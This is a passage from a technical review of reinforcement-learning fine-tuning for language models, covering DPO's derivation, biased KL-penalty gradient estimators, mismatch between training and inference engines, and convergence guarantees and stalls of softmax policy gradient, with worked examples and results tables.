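| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

The balanced rule came first in three of the four settings, but usually by a small margin. It reached the highest peak accuracy during training in only two. Huang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, a stronger claim than these figures support.

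Answers can also get longer under a per-token loss. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, found that answers kept getting longer even on simple questions the model had answered correctly at its first attempt. The paper attributes this to the per-token loss giving longer answers more credit. That explanation is incomplete, because expected reward includes neither a bonus nor a penalty for length, so a model can drift towards longer answers without any loss in J.

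### DPO: fitting the optimum's formula to comparisons

DPO starts from the same stated objective as penalised reinforcement learning, with a reward that reflects people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual route first trains a reward model on those choices and then runs PPO. Rafailov and colleagues merged the two stages into one supervised loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation:

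1. Assume that a person prefers answer y₁ to y₂ with probability S( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).
2. Rearrange the formula for the tilted distribution to express the reward through the optimal policy: r(y) = β log( π\*(y)/π_0(y) ) + β log Z.
3. Substitute this into the first line, where the terms with Z cancel.
4. Replace π\* with the network's policy π_θ, and choose the weights that make the recorded choices most likely.

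For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the program minimises

−log S( β log( π_θ(y_w)/π_0(y_w) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l)/π_0(y_l) ) )

In the example, the rewards of C and B differ by 0.5, so people following this model would prefer C about 62 per cent of the time. The formula gives 50 per cent for the base model, where both ratios are 1, and 62 per cent for the tilted distribution at β = 0.25. With unlimited comparisons of all the answers, the loss is lowest at exactly that tilted distribution.

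DPO also avoids some difficulties of gradient ascent on expected reward. If each answer has its own logit, the loss is convex in the logits, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The program can compute the gradient from the recorded pairs, without the noise of sampling answers from the policy.

These advantages depend on several assumptions in the derivation, including that choices are random in the way step 1 describes. If each pair appears in the data only once and no choices contradict each other, the loss keeps falling as the rejected answers' probabilities approach zero, whatever the value of β. The loss then has no minimum at finite logits, so only the limited number of training steps keeps the policy near the base model.

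Step 4 assumes that the network can express π\*. If it cannot, DPO and penalised reinforcement learning generally have different optima. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π‖π\*), which depends on the answers the policy itself gives. DPO fits the recorded comparisons as closely as possible, including those between answers the trained policy would rarely write.

The data must also connect all the answers that matter. If people compare only A and B in the example, the loss depends only on the ratio of those two probabilities. The policies (0.575, 0.425, 0) and (0.0575, 0.0425, 0.90) both have the tilted distribution's ratio, so they have the same loss, although the first never answers C and the second answers C 90% of the time. Penalised reinforcement learning would sample C and score it. In DPO, the probability of C depends on the starting point and on how the network generalises. Rafailov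 and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises beyond its training data compared with an explicit reward model.

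## Errors in the KL penalty and in the sampling engine

In language-model training, two details of the code can make the update differ from the one a correct formula specifies. First, the program has to estimate the KL penalty from samples, and the obvious way to code the estimate gives the wrong gradient. Second, one program usually generates the answers while another computes the gradients, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same answer.

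### Three estimates of the penalty

The reverse KL, KL(π‖π_0), is an average over every possible answer, so programs estimate it from the answers they sample. Most use one of three estimators that John Schulman described in a blog post. With w = π_0(y)/π(y), they are:

- k1 = −log w
- k2 = ½ (log w)²
- k3 = w − 1 − log w

k1 is the quantity that the KL divergence averages. k3 adds w − 1, which averages to zero over the policy's own answers, so k1 and k3 both have the reverse KL as their average. Practitioners often prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less. k2 has a different average, although it is close when the two policies are close.

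The gradients below are for the three-answer example, with the tilted distribution at β = 0.25 as the current policy. They are taken with respect to the three logits.

| | Value for A, B, C | Average value | Average gradient when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.75, 1.25, 3.25 | 0.917 | 0, 0, 0 |
| k2 | 0.28, 0.78, 5.29 | 1.735 | −0.71, 0.11, 0.60 |
| k3 | 0.36, 0.54, 2.29 | 0.917 | −0.47, 0.23, 0.25 |
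| True reverse KL | | 0.917 | −0.71, 0.11, 0.60 |

Only k2, the estimator with the wrong average, has the right gradient. The reason is that the weights affect the average in two ways: they change the value of k for each answer, and they change how often each answer occurs. For any estimator k,

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

A program that adds k to the loss and differentiates it gets only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived this term for each estimator:

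1. For k1 it is the average of ∇log π, which is zero.
2. For k2 it is the average of log(π/π_0) ∇log π, which is the gradient of the reverse KL.
3. For k3 it is the average of −w ∇log π. Since π times w is π_0, this equals −Σ π_0(y) ∇log π(y), the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_0‖π).

(Papers differ in their names for the two divergences, and Tang and Munos call KL(π_0‖π) the reverse one.)

Used as a loss, k1 therefore adds noise but no penalty, so training moves towards the always-C policy. With k3, training moves towards the forward-KL optimum, which answers C 73 per cent of the time in the example. That policy has an expected reward of 0.753, but its reverse KL is 2.79, so its penalised objective is only 0.055, the same as the base model's before training. The true optimum scores 0.187. GRPO's published loss uses k3, so its penalty is also forward KL.

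The penalty from k3 is also an unintended result of its formula. Tang and Munos point out that k1 + λ(w − 1) has the right average for every λ, but its gradient as a loss is λ times the forward-KL gradient. Someone who chose λ to reduce variance would unknowingly set the penalty's strength.

The older practice is to subtract β times the estimate from the reward without differentiating the estimate, which gives only the second term of the equation. For k1 the first term is zero, so the second is the whole gradient, and sampling adds noise but no bias. Putting k3 in the reward gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient. For a single choice, this penalises KL(π‖π_0) − KL(π_0‖π). The forward KL grows without limit as the policy stops giving an answer that the base model gives, so the penalty can fall without limit and the training objective has no optimum.

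### How much the choice matters in training

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a task with 100 possible answers and random rewards. With the correct gradient, using more samples per step brought the policy closer to the tilted distribution, as expected if the remaining error is noise. With k3 as a loss, using more samples brought the policy closer to the forward-KL optimum instead.

Their results on language models depended on how far the policy moved. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics at β = 0.001, k3 and the correct gradient gave similar rewards for the same KL. They suggest this was because the policy stayed close to the base model, where the two divergences are nearly equal. They then trained the small model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters by minimising the KL divergence between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced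 the divergence, while k3 made little progress.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, ran a broader comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH set of competition problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The outcomes broadly followed the algebra:

| | Aim of training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | The stated optimum | Stable |
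| k3 in the loss | A forward-KL optimum | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | No penalty, extra noise | Unstable at some β for Qwen and at all but one for Llama |
| k3 in the reward | No optimum | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

At β = 0.05, putting k1 in the reward also gave better accuracy than putting k3 in the loss. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on university science questions, which the training did not include. For Llama, the gains were 16 and 4 per cent. In a shorter Qwen run, adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, also beat k3 in the loss.

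These scores measure accuracy rather than the penalised objective, so they do not show the size of the suboptimality gap. A lower β raised accuracy with both stable methods, and in a separate test on code the runs with no penalty did best. Some of the advantage of k1 in the reward may therefore come from a penalty that restrains the policy less, rather than from a more accurate gradient. Shah and colleagues looked at entropy and forward KL during training and found no clear explanation for the difference.

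When an answer has many tokens, programs usually compute k for each token and add up the results. Differentiating this sum as a loss leaves out each token's effect on the divergence at later positions. The full gradient of the reverse KL includes that effect by multiplying each token's score function by the divergence from that token to the end of the answer. Even k2, applied token by token, gives only part of that gradient. In the imitation test, the full gradient reduced the divergence faster than any token-level loss.

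Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, nevertheless recommend the token-level penalty for reasoning models, because in a long answer the alternative would make the update to each early token depend on the penalties for all later tokens. Their method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a mathematics benchmark, to 53.9 per cent, against 50.8 with GRPO. However, it also replaced the fixed base model in the penalty with a moving average of the policy's own weights, so the gain does not show which gradient is better.

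*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces noise in the KL estimate by calculating exactly over all possible next tokens at each position, instead of using only the sampled token. It also derives an unbiased gradient estimator from this calculation.

All these results require samples from the policy being trained, but in practice the tokens nearly always come from a slightly different policy. According to the documentation of PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 then no longer estimates either KL divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) adds that the gradient of k2 also becomes biased, though generally less than the others.

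### One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

Training systems generate answers with an inference engine built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with a separate training engine. After an update, the system copies the new weights to the inference engine, but the two engines still assign different probabilities to the same token.

One cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. An inference engine writes one token at a time, while a training engine processes a whole answer at once, so even the same kernels (the routines that run on the graphics processor) may add numbers in a different order. Often the engines also use different kernels, or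 the inference engine stores its numbers less precisely to save time. In systems that don't wait for each batch to finish, the inference engine may also be running older weights.

The disagreement is usually tiny but occasionally large, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A rounding difference can change which ones are used. *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two engines on about 12 million tokens from each of two models. The odds the engines assigned to a token differed by a factor of more than 2.7 for about 1 token in 3,600 in an ordinary model, and about 1 in 90 in a mixture-of-experts model. In a smaller check of the mixture-of-experts model, the engines chose the same subnetworks in all 24 layers at only 8 per cent of positions.

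### Why the mismatch is a bias

Write p for the training engine's probabilities and q for the inference engine's. The program draws a token from q but computes its score function, ∇log p, from p. Marek and Ryabinin split the average update after a given piece of text into two parts:

E_q[R ∇log p] = E_q[R] · E_q[∇log p] + Cov_q(R, ∇log p)

The covariance is the learning signal, because it depends on which tokens led to higher rewards. The first part, called drift, is zero when p = q. When p and q differ and the average reward is positive, drift pulls the training engine's policy towards the inference engine's.

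Suppose every answer in the three-answer example earned a reward of 1, so there was nothing to learn. The training engine assigns probabilities (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), but rounding makes the inference engine sample from (0.89, 0.10, 0.01). With a step size of 1, the average update then lowers A's logit by 0.01 and raises B's by 0.01. If, with the new weights, the inference engine still gives B slightly more probability than the training engine does, the next update raises B's logit again, and a larger batch would not remove this drift because it only reduces noise.

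Subtracting the average reward would remove the drift here, but not within long answers, because GRPO subtracts one number per prompt while the expected reward rises after a promising start and falls after a mistake. Marek and Ryabinin tested this explanation by slightly altering the inference engine's weights while training Qwen3-1.7B on an arithmetic game. When they regularly copied the policy's weights to the inference engine, training was least stable with rewards of 0 and 1 and most stable with group-centred rewards. When they never updated the inference engine, training was stable only with rewards of 0 and 1. This pattern fits a feedback loop, since a fixed inference engine gives the policy a fixed target to imitate.

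PPO's clipped ratio does not correct the mismatch between the training and inference engines. Many programs recompute the old probability with the training engine, so the ratio starts at exactly 1 however much the inference engine's probability differed. Other programs use the inference engine's recorded probability in the ratio, and the clip then drops some gradients where the two engines differ greatly. Smaller differences remain uncorrected, and a step that makes a token more likely in the training engine may not make it more likely in the inference engine.

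*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch with VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with REINFORCE. With vLLM as the inference engine, the training reward peaked at 0.574 around step 280 and then fell to 0.255, while with VeXact it reached 0.753. The score on a mathematics competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067 with vLLM and reached 0.534 with VeXact.

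When the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO, the reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM and recomputed probabilities, it fell to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. With vLLM's recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4. In the run with recomputed probabilities, k1 and k3 estimates of the distance between the new and old policies stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, so an engineer watching them would have missed the problem.

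Some mismatches are less harmful. In one experiment by Marek and Ryabinin, the same 30-billion-parameter model trained stably for 800 steps without correction, even though the inference engine used mildly reduced precision. They had trouble finding natural settings in which the best corrections clearly differed, and suggest that drift takes time to build up.

### Corrections and their costs

VeXact removes the source of the bias by making the two engines produce the same results, but kernels that sum in a fixed order are slower and do not help when the inference engine runs older weights. Switching both engines to FP16, a number format with finer rounding, is simpler but only reduces the mismatch.

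Another remedy multiplies each sampled token's gradient by p/q, its importance weight. As *QaRL* (2026) explains, this weight is separate from PPO's ratio, since it compares two engines running the same network instead of two successive policies. Weighting the whole answer by the product of its tokens' weights would remove the bias exactly, but small differences compound. If p exceeded q by 1 per cent on each of 1,000 tokens, the product would be about 21,000. Programs therefore usually weight each token separately, which leaves some bias because the inference engine also affects the text that precedes each token.

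Even single-token weights can be very large. Yu and colleagues calculated that exact token weights raised their bound on the gradient's squared error more than twentyfold in a trained mixture-of-experts model. Capping the weights, or dropping tokens with extreme ones, reduces the noise but brings back some bias. Yu and colleagues propose a cap that is tighter for tokens the training engine considers likely. Their average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent over three runs, were:

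| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Exact token weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| Extreme tokens dropped (IcePop) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Cap depending on probability | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The new cap scored highest each time, but it led IcePop by less than one point, and the standard deviations across runs were as high as 0.7. A poor correction can give worse results than no correction. Capping every weight at 1 reduced accuracy on the first model to 8.75 per cent.

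In the VeXact experiments, capping token weights while also discarding whole answers with too much accumulated mismatch gave the closest match to the mismatch-free run. Discarding answers wastes some samples, and engineers have to guess the thresholds without a mismatch-free run for comparison.

Marek and Ryabinin's score centring subtracts the average score function under q from each token's score function. This cancels the drift exactly without using an importance weight, which can be huge. A smaller bias remains because the covariance is still measured under q instead of p. The inference engine must also record the probabilities of many candidate tokens at each position, although 32 were enough in their tests. Score centring matched or beat importance weighting when the inference engine used reduced precision, and its lead grew as the precision fell. When samples came from older network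 weights, combining the two methods worked better than importance weighting alone. Lambert covers score centring in the RLHF Book.

Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, find that the method can still fail once the policy has moved far from the one that generated the answers. They change the objective by adding a reverse-KL penalty that keeps the two policies close. This change improves stability, and they report the best final results on all six of their agent tasks.

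Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, base their method on a KL penalty that uses the inference engine's policy as the reference policy. They use regression to fit the tilted distribution around that policy, without importance weights. Their method matched DeepCoder, a public coding model, with about a third as many training answers, even when the inference engine's weights were up to 400 updates old.

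The drawback is that the reference policy changes each time the system copies its weights to the inference engine, so the tilts accumulate. If every round reached its optimum, five rounds at β = 0.25 in the three-answer example would give the tilted distribution for β = 0.05, under which the policy almost always answers C.

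## When gradient ascent reaches the optimum and when it stalls

If a program avoids all the errors described so far and follows the exact gradient of the stated objective, theorems guarantee that it reaches the optimum on small problems, even though J is not concave. But it can take an enormous number of steps, and the guarantee weakens when answers share weights.

### Gradient domination

On a non-concave function, a slope near zero may mean the highest peak, a lower peak or a plateau. The last two cannot occur if the function satisfies gradient domination, meaning that for every policy

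J(π\*) − J(π) ≤ constant × size of the gradient at π

A nearly flat point is then always a nearly optimal one.

Agarwal and colleagues prove such an inequality for policies whose parameters are the action probabilities. They start from Kakade and Langford's identity, which expresses the gap as a sum of the advantages of the optimal policy's actions, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits each state. The gradient contains the same advantages, but weighted by how often the current policy visits each state. Switching between these weightings introduces a factor of at most D/(1 − γ), where D is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state to how often training starts there.

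If training never starts from states that matter, D is infinite and the inequality is useless. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of H + 2 states in which only the far end gives a reward and only one of four actions leads towards it. Training always starts at the near end. For H = 600, if the right action has a probability below one quarter in every state, the gap is at least 75, but the gradient is shorter than 10⁻⁷¹, which a computer could not distinguish from rounding error.

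With a softmax, gradient domination is no longer enough to show that gradient ascent reaches the optimum. The slope for each logit contains the action's probability as an extra factor, so it can vanish while a better action is still available. Agarwal and colleagues still prove that softmax gradient ascent converges to the optimum if each action in each state has its own logit, the gradients are exact, the step size is at most (1 − γ)³/8, and every state has a positive probability of being the starting state.

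The proof is by contradiction. Each step raises the value of every state, so the values approach a limit. Suppose that in some state an action remains better than this limit. The gradient tends to zero, so the action's probability must too. But the action's advantage eventually stays positive, so its logit keeps rising, and its probability can vanish only if another logit rises without bound, which a longer argument rules out.

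### The 1/t rate and its constant

This theorem has no time limit. The 2020 paper by Mei and colleagues supplied a rate, and for a single decision the argument is short:

1. The slope for the best answer's logit is its probability times its advantage. Its advantage is the suboptimality gap, so the gradient is at least as long as that probability times the gap.
2. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gradient changes at a rate of at most 5/2 as the logits move. A step of size 2/5 therefore raises J by at least one fifth of the gradient's squared length.
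3. Let c be the lowest probability that the best answer has during the run. Each step then reduces a gap δ by at least c²δ²/5.
4. It follows that the gap after t steps is at most 5/(c²t).

In the three-answer example, C's probability never falls below its starting value of 0.01, so c = 0.01 and the bound is 50,000/t. This guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after 500,000 steps. The actual run needs fewer than 500 steps of that size, so the bound overestimates the number of steps by a factor of about a thousand.

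If all K answers start out equally likely, c is at least 1/K and the bound becomes 5K²/t. That bound is informative for ten answers, but not for the 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts that are 20 word fragments long.

Mei and colleagues also prove that softmax gradient ascent cannot converge faster than 1/t in the long run, at any step size up to 1. The gradient shrinks with the gap, so progress slows near the optimum. Late in the example, when only B and C matter, a step of size 1 reduces B's probability q by about q². Halving the remaining gap therefore takes about as long as the final phase has lasted so far.

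A similar bound holds for tasks with many states, where c is the lowest probability the policy gives the best action in any state at any point in the run. Nobody knows c before the run, and it can be extremely small.

### A task that takes doubly exponential time

How small c can become was an open question until Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) answered it in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. They constructed tasks in which softmax gradient ascent with step size η needs at least

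(c₁/η) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1 − γ)))

steps to bring the average gap down to 0.07. Here |S| is the number of states, c₁ and c₂ are fixed positive constants, and 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which later rewards still count. The horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent, which makes the growth doubly exponential. The conditions are otherwise favourable: the gradients are exact, the starting policy chooses evenly among at most three actions, and training starts from every state equally often.

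The task is a chain of numbered states. In each state s from 3 upwards, the policy can do one of three things:

| Action | Immediate reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | about 0.5 | The task ends |
| Gamble | about 0.5 | The task usually ends, but sometimes continues to the gateway of state s − 2 |
| Continue | 0 | The policy moves to the gateway of state s − 1 |

At each gateway, the policy can leave with a reward of about 0.5 or enter the state behind it. The chain ends at states 1 and 2, where one action gives a reward near 1 and the other gives a reward near −1. The optimal policy continues to the end of the chain and collects almost 1.

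States 1 and 2 initially have an expected value of zero because the policy chooses their good and bad actions equally often. Continuing from state 3 is then worth less than leaving, so gradient ascent makes continuing less likely. Once the policy has learned state s − 2, gambling becomes attractive in state s, and gradient ascent raises its probability. By the time continuing is the best action, its probability and softmax gradient are tiny. Cen and Chi give the same explanation for the slow convergence.

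States 1 and 2 each exist in many copies, so the policy rarely visits any one copy and needs at least about |S|/η steps to learn them. Each later state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed for the state two places before it. At γ = 0.99, the proof allows a chain of up to 18 numbered states, so this increase can occur eight times in succession. Ignoring constants, the last of these times is at least about the 26th power of the first.

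Li and colleagues prove the bound by tracking the algorithm's steps, without relying on any unproved hypothesis about computational complexity. The bound applies to one algorithm and does not show that the task itself is hard. It is also a worst-case result, and the theorem requires |S| to be at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶, which at γ = 0.99 is a constant times 10¹². Still, it shows that an algorithm can converge in the limit and yet make no useful progress in any realistic time.

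### How natural gradients and regularisation avoid the delay

The natural gradient cancels the factors for action probability and visit frequency, so an action that has become rare recovers at a speed that depends only on its advantage. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, from a uniform starting policy and with a large enough step size, exact natural gradient ascent comes within ε of the optimum in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) steps. This bound does not depend on the number of states or on D. For γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a gap of 0.07, it is about 290,000 steps.

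In the three-answer example, twenty natural gradient steps of size 1 reduce the gap to about 0.0002. This speed depends on exact gradients, since the method can converge to a bad answer when gradients are estimated from samples.

Agarwal and colleagues keep probabilities away from zero by adding a log barrier to the objective, which is a small multiple of the average of log π(a | s) over all states and actions. The barrier falls towards minus infinity as any probability approaches zero. They show that at any nearly flat point of the new objective, every action with a positive advantage has a probability of at least 1/(2|A|), where |A| is the number of actions. The softmax factor can then no longer make the gradient tiny when a better action exists. The number of steps grows only polynomially in the size of the problem and in D.

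Engineers more often add an entropy bonus, τ times −Σ π log π, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability across answers. The bonus stays finite when a probability reaches zero, so Agarwal and colleagues doubted that it would give a polynomial rate. In 2020, Mei and colleagues proved that gradient ascent with this bonus converges exponentially when there is a single decision. Each step multiplies the distance from the optimal logits by at most 1 − τη π_min, where π_min is the probability of the least likely answer.

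With an entropy bonus, gradient ascent converges to a different optimum, in which each action's probability is proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the action's reward and τ is the weight on the bonus. Mei and colleagues suggest removing the bonus after a first phase, but the length of that phase grows as e^(1/τ).

The reverse KL penalty is an entropy bonus with β log π_0(y) added to the reward, so the same reasoning applies. With β = 0.25 and a step size of 1, the guaranteed reduction is 0.25 per cent per step when the rarest answer has a probability of 0.01. For a language model, the rarest text has a probability so close to zero that the guaranteed reduction is negligible.

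The forward KL penalty in GRPO's published loss is a log barrier weighted by the base model's probabilities, so it strongly protects answers the base model gives often but hardly any of the rare ones.

### Shared features and local maxima

All these guarantees assume that each answer has its own logit. When answers share parameters, the objective can have local maxima below the optimum. Minmin Chen and co-authors proved in 2019 that there can be exponentially many, as Mei and colleagues note in their 2023 paper.

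One might expect trouble only when the features cannot represent the rewards. Lin and colleagues show that representing them exactly is neither necessary nor sufficient. In both of the following cases, each answer has two features, and the weights (1.5, 1) reproduce all three rewards exactly:

| Rewards | Features of the three answers | Result of gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 8, 3 | (8, 0), (4, 2), (2, 0) | Reaches 12 from any start |
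| 12, 8, 4 | (8, 0), (2, 5), (2, 1) | Never reaches 12 from some starts |

The difference arises when the policy mostly gives the answer worth 8. Gradient ascent then makes the worst answer less likely by moving the weights along the difference between its features and those of the answer worth 8.

In the first case this difference is (2, 2), which raises the score of the best answer relative to the middle one. In the second case it is (0, 4), which lowers the best answer relative to the middle one even faster than it lowers the worst. If the best answer starts out rare enough, its own contribution to the gradient is too small to reverse this.

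Mei and colleagues found that ascent always succeeds if some weighting of the features ranks the answers in the order of their rewards and if each answer's feature vector has a larger dot product with itself than with any other answer's. The ranking can be correct even if the scores the weighting gives are far from the rewards.

The ranking helps because it supplies a direction in which the weights never move backwards. Each step's movement along that direction is proportional to the covariance between the rewards and the correctly ordered scores, which is never negative because the two have the same ordering.

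In the four-action example where ascent settled on the action worth 8, no such weighting exists. The actions' scores are −2w₂, w₂, −w₁ and 2w₁. Ranking the first above the second requires a negative w₂, and ranking the third above the fourth requires a negative w₁. The second score is then negative and the third positive, so those two actions are in the wrong order.

Lin and colleagues (2025) extended the result to noisy rewards and sampled actions. Under their conditions on the features, the gap after T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T if the step size suits the problem, and any constant step size eventually leads to the optimum. These results cover a single decision with fixed features and distinct rewards. The ordering condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Mei and colleagues plot a case that violates it where gradient ascent still reaches the optimum.

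Theorems on very wide networks handle shared parameters by approximating the network with a model that is linear in those parameters. They typically assume that the network is wide enough for its tangent kernel to stay almost fixed, that functions built from this kernel can represent the values of actions, and that the training data cover the states that matter. In 2019, Boyi Liu and co-authors gave conditions under which TRPO with neural networks returns a nearly optimal policy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this analysis does not explicitly consider networks that cannot express the policies it needs.

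### Assumptions that fail for a language model

| Assumption in the theorems | Usual practice with language models |
|---|---|
| Each answer has its own logit, or the features stay fixed | All answers share weights, and the features change during training |
| The gradient of J is exact or unbiased | Small samples add noise, while surrogate losses and engine mismatch add bias |
| Training starts from every state | Training starts only from prompts, so the model reaches a half-written solution only by writing it |
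| γ is below 1 | γ is 1, which makes every factor of 1/(1 − γ) infinite |
| The best answer keeps a reasonable probability | The best answer may have a probability below one in a billion |
| The run can continue indefinitely | Runs often last hundreds or thousands of steps |

Treating the whole answer as one decision avoids the problem with γ, but the bound then depends heavily on the constant c. If the best answer has a probability of one in a billion, the bound 5/(c²t) guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only after 5 × 10¹⁹ steps. Training can still succeed when the bound is this loose, and shared weights can help the model find good answers much faster than separate logits would, but the theorems give no reason to assume that a finished run is near the optimum.

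### Prompts whose rewards hardly vary

One obstacle needs no special chain or unfortunate features. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for a prompt vanishes when the rewards of the model's answers hardly vary, however far the average is from the optimum. A short argument gives the same conclusion:

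1. With the average reward J as the baseline, the gradient for a prompt is the average of (r(y) − J) ∇log π(y).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most σ, the standard deviation of the reward, times the root-mean-square length of ∇log π(y).
3. For an answer of L tokens, ∇log π(y) is a sum of L terms, each no longer than √2 G. Here G is the largest factor by which a small change in the weights can move the logits at any position.
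4. The gradient is therefore no longer than √2 L G σ.

The bound Razin and colleagues published is 6 L G σ^(2/3) for rewards between −1 and 1. Both bounds go to zero as σ does, and neither contains the distance to the best reward.

In the three-answer example, a policy with probabilities (0.001, 0.998, 0.001) has an expected reward of 0.5 and a gap of 0.5. Nearly every answer is a B, so σ is only 0.022, and the gradient with respect to the logits has a length of 0.0007. At the base model, the gradient was about 90 times as long, at 0.064.

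PPO has the same weakness, because on the first step after each new batch its gradient equals the gradient of the expected reward. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a low-variance prompt still has the same negligible share of the update.

GRPO divides each prompt's advantages by σ, the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, which partly corrects for small gradients. If two equally likely answers earn 0.50 and 0.51, the division restores a gradient of normal size. It helps less when the good answer is rare: if a single correct answer has small probability p, the gradient for its logit rises only from about p to about √p. When all the sampled answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, so rescaling has no effect.

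Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation tasks, with the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the tasks, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation. For each task, they then calculated the correlation between a prompt's initial σ and the change in its average reward during training:

| | NarrativeQA | ToTTo | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
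| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Supervised learning | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

In NarrativeQA (answering questions about stories) and ToTTo (describing tables), reinforcement learning mostly raised rewards on prompts whose rewards already varied, while supervised learning raised rewards more evenly across prompts. In IMDB (continuing film reviews), most low-variance prompts already had high rewards, so neither method had much room to improve them.

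Poor sampling could also explain this pattern. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the exact gradient. They first trained each network to spread its probability over several labels per input, and then rewarded a single label with 1 and all others with −1. For some inputs, the network had learned not to give the rewarded label. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on these inputs in a reasonable time, while supervised learning on the same labels quickly reached the maximum.

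Supervised learning avoids this problem because its gradient is not multiplied by the answer's probability. In the three-answer example, a supervised step towards C has a slope of 0.99 for C's logit, compared with 0.0095 for the exact policy gradient. For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning takes time of at least order 1/σ² to make the correct label the most likely one, whereas supervised learning takes only order log(1/σ).

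They also tried several remedies on NarrativeQA. The table gives the best training reward among the settings they tested for each:

| | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10 to 1,000 times higher | 0.053 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 0.077 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.080 |
| Supervised learning first | 0.537 |

When the supervised phase used only 40 per cent of the steps and 1 per cent of the labelled inputs, later reinforcement learning still reached 96 per cent of the reward it reached after a full phase. This suggests that the phase helps by making rewards vary as well as by teaching the task. The models were small by present standards, and none of the rewards came from human feedback, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

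### Entropy and the base model

A policy that almost always gives the same answer has low entropy, so its rewards vary little. With the probabilities (0.001, 0.998, 0.001), all eight answers in a group are B 98 per cent of the time, and GRPO then makes no update from the reward.

Low entropy alone does not show whether a run has reached the optimum or stalled. Under exact gradient ascent in the example, entropy starts at 0.36, rises to about 0.79 while the policy moves from A to B, and falls to about 0.23 when B reaches 95 per cent. The optimal policy, which always chooses C, also has low entropy, at zero.

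An entropy bonus keeps the policy spread out but does not direct it towards better answers. Mei and colleagues note that the exploration it encourages does not depend on what the learner is still uncertain about. Among 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts, most of the extra probability goes to worthless ones, which probably explains why the bonus failed on NarrativeQA.

The base model therefore largely determines what training can find. In the example, a group of eight base-model answers misses C about 92 per cent of the time. If the program subtracts the group's mean reward and each answer has its own logit, a group without C leaves C's logit unchanged, and B's logit rises relative to C's if the group contains both As and Bs. C takes 13 groups on average to first appear, and an answer with a probability of one in a billion would take 125 million.

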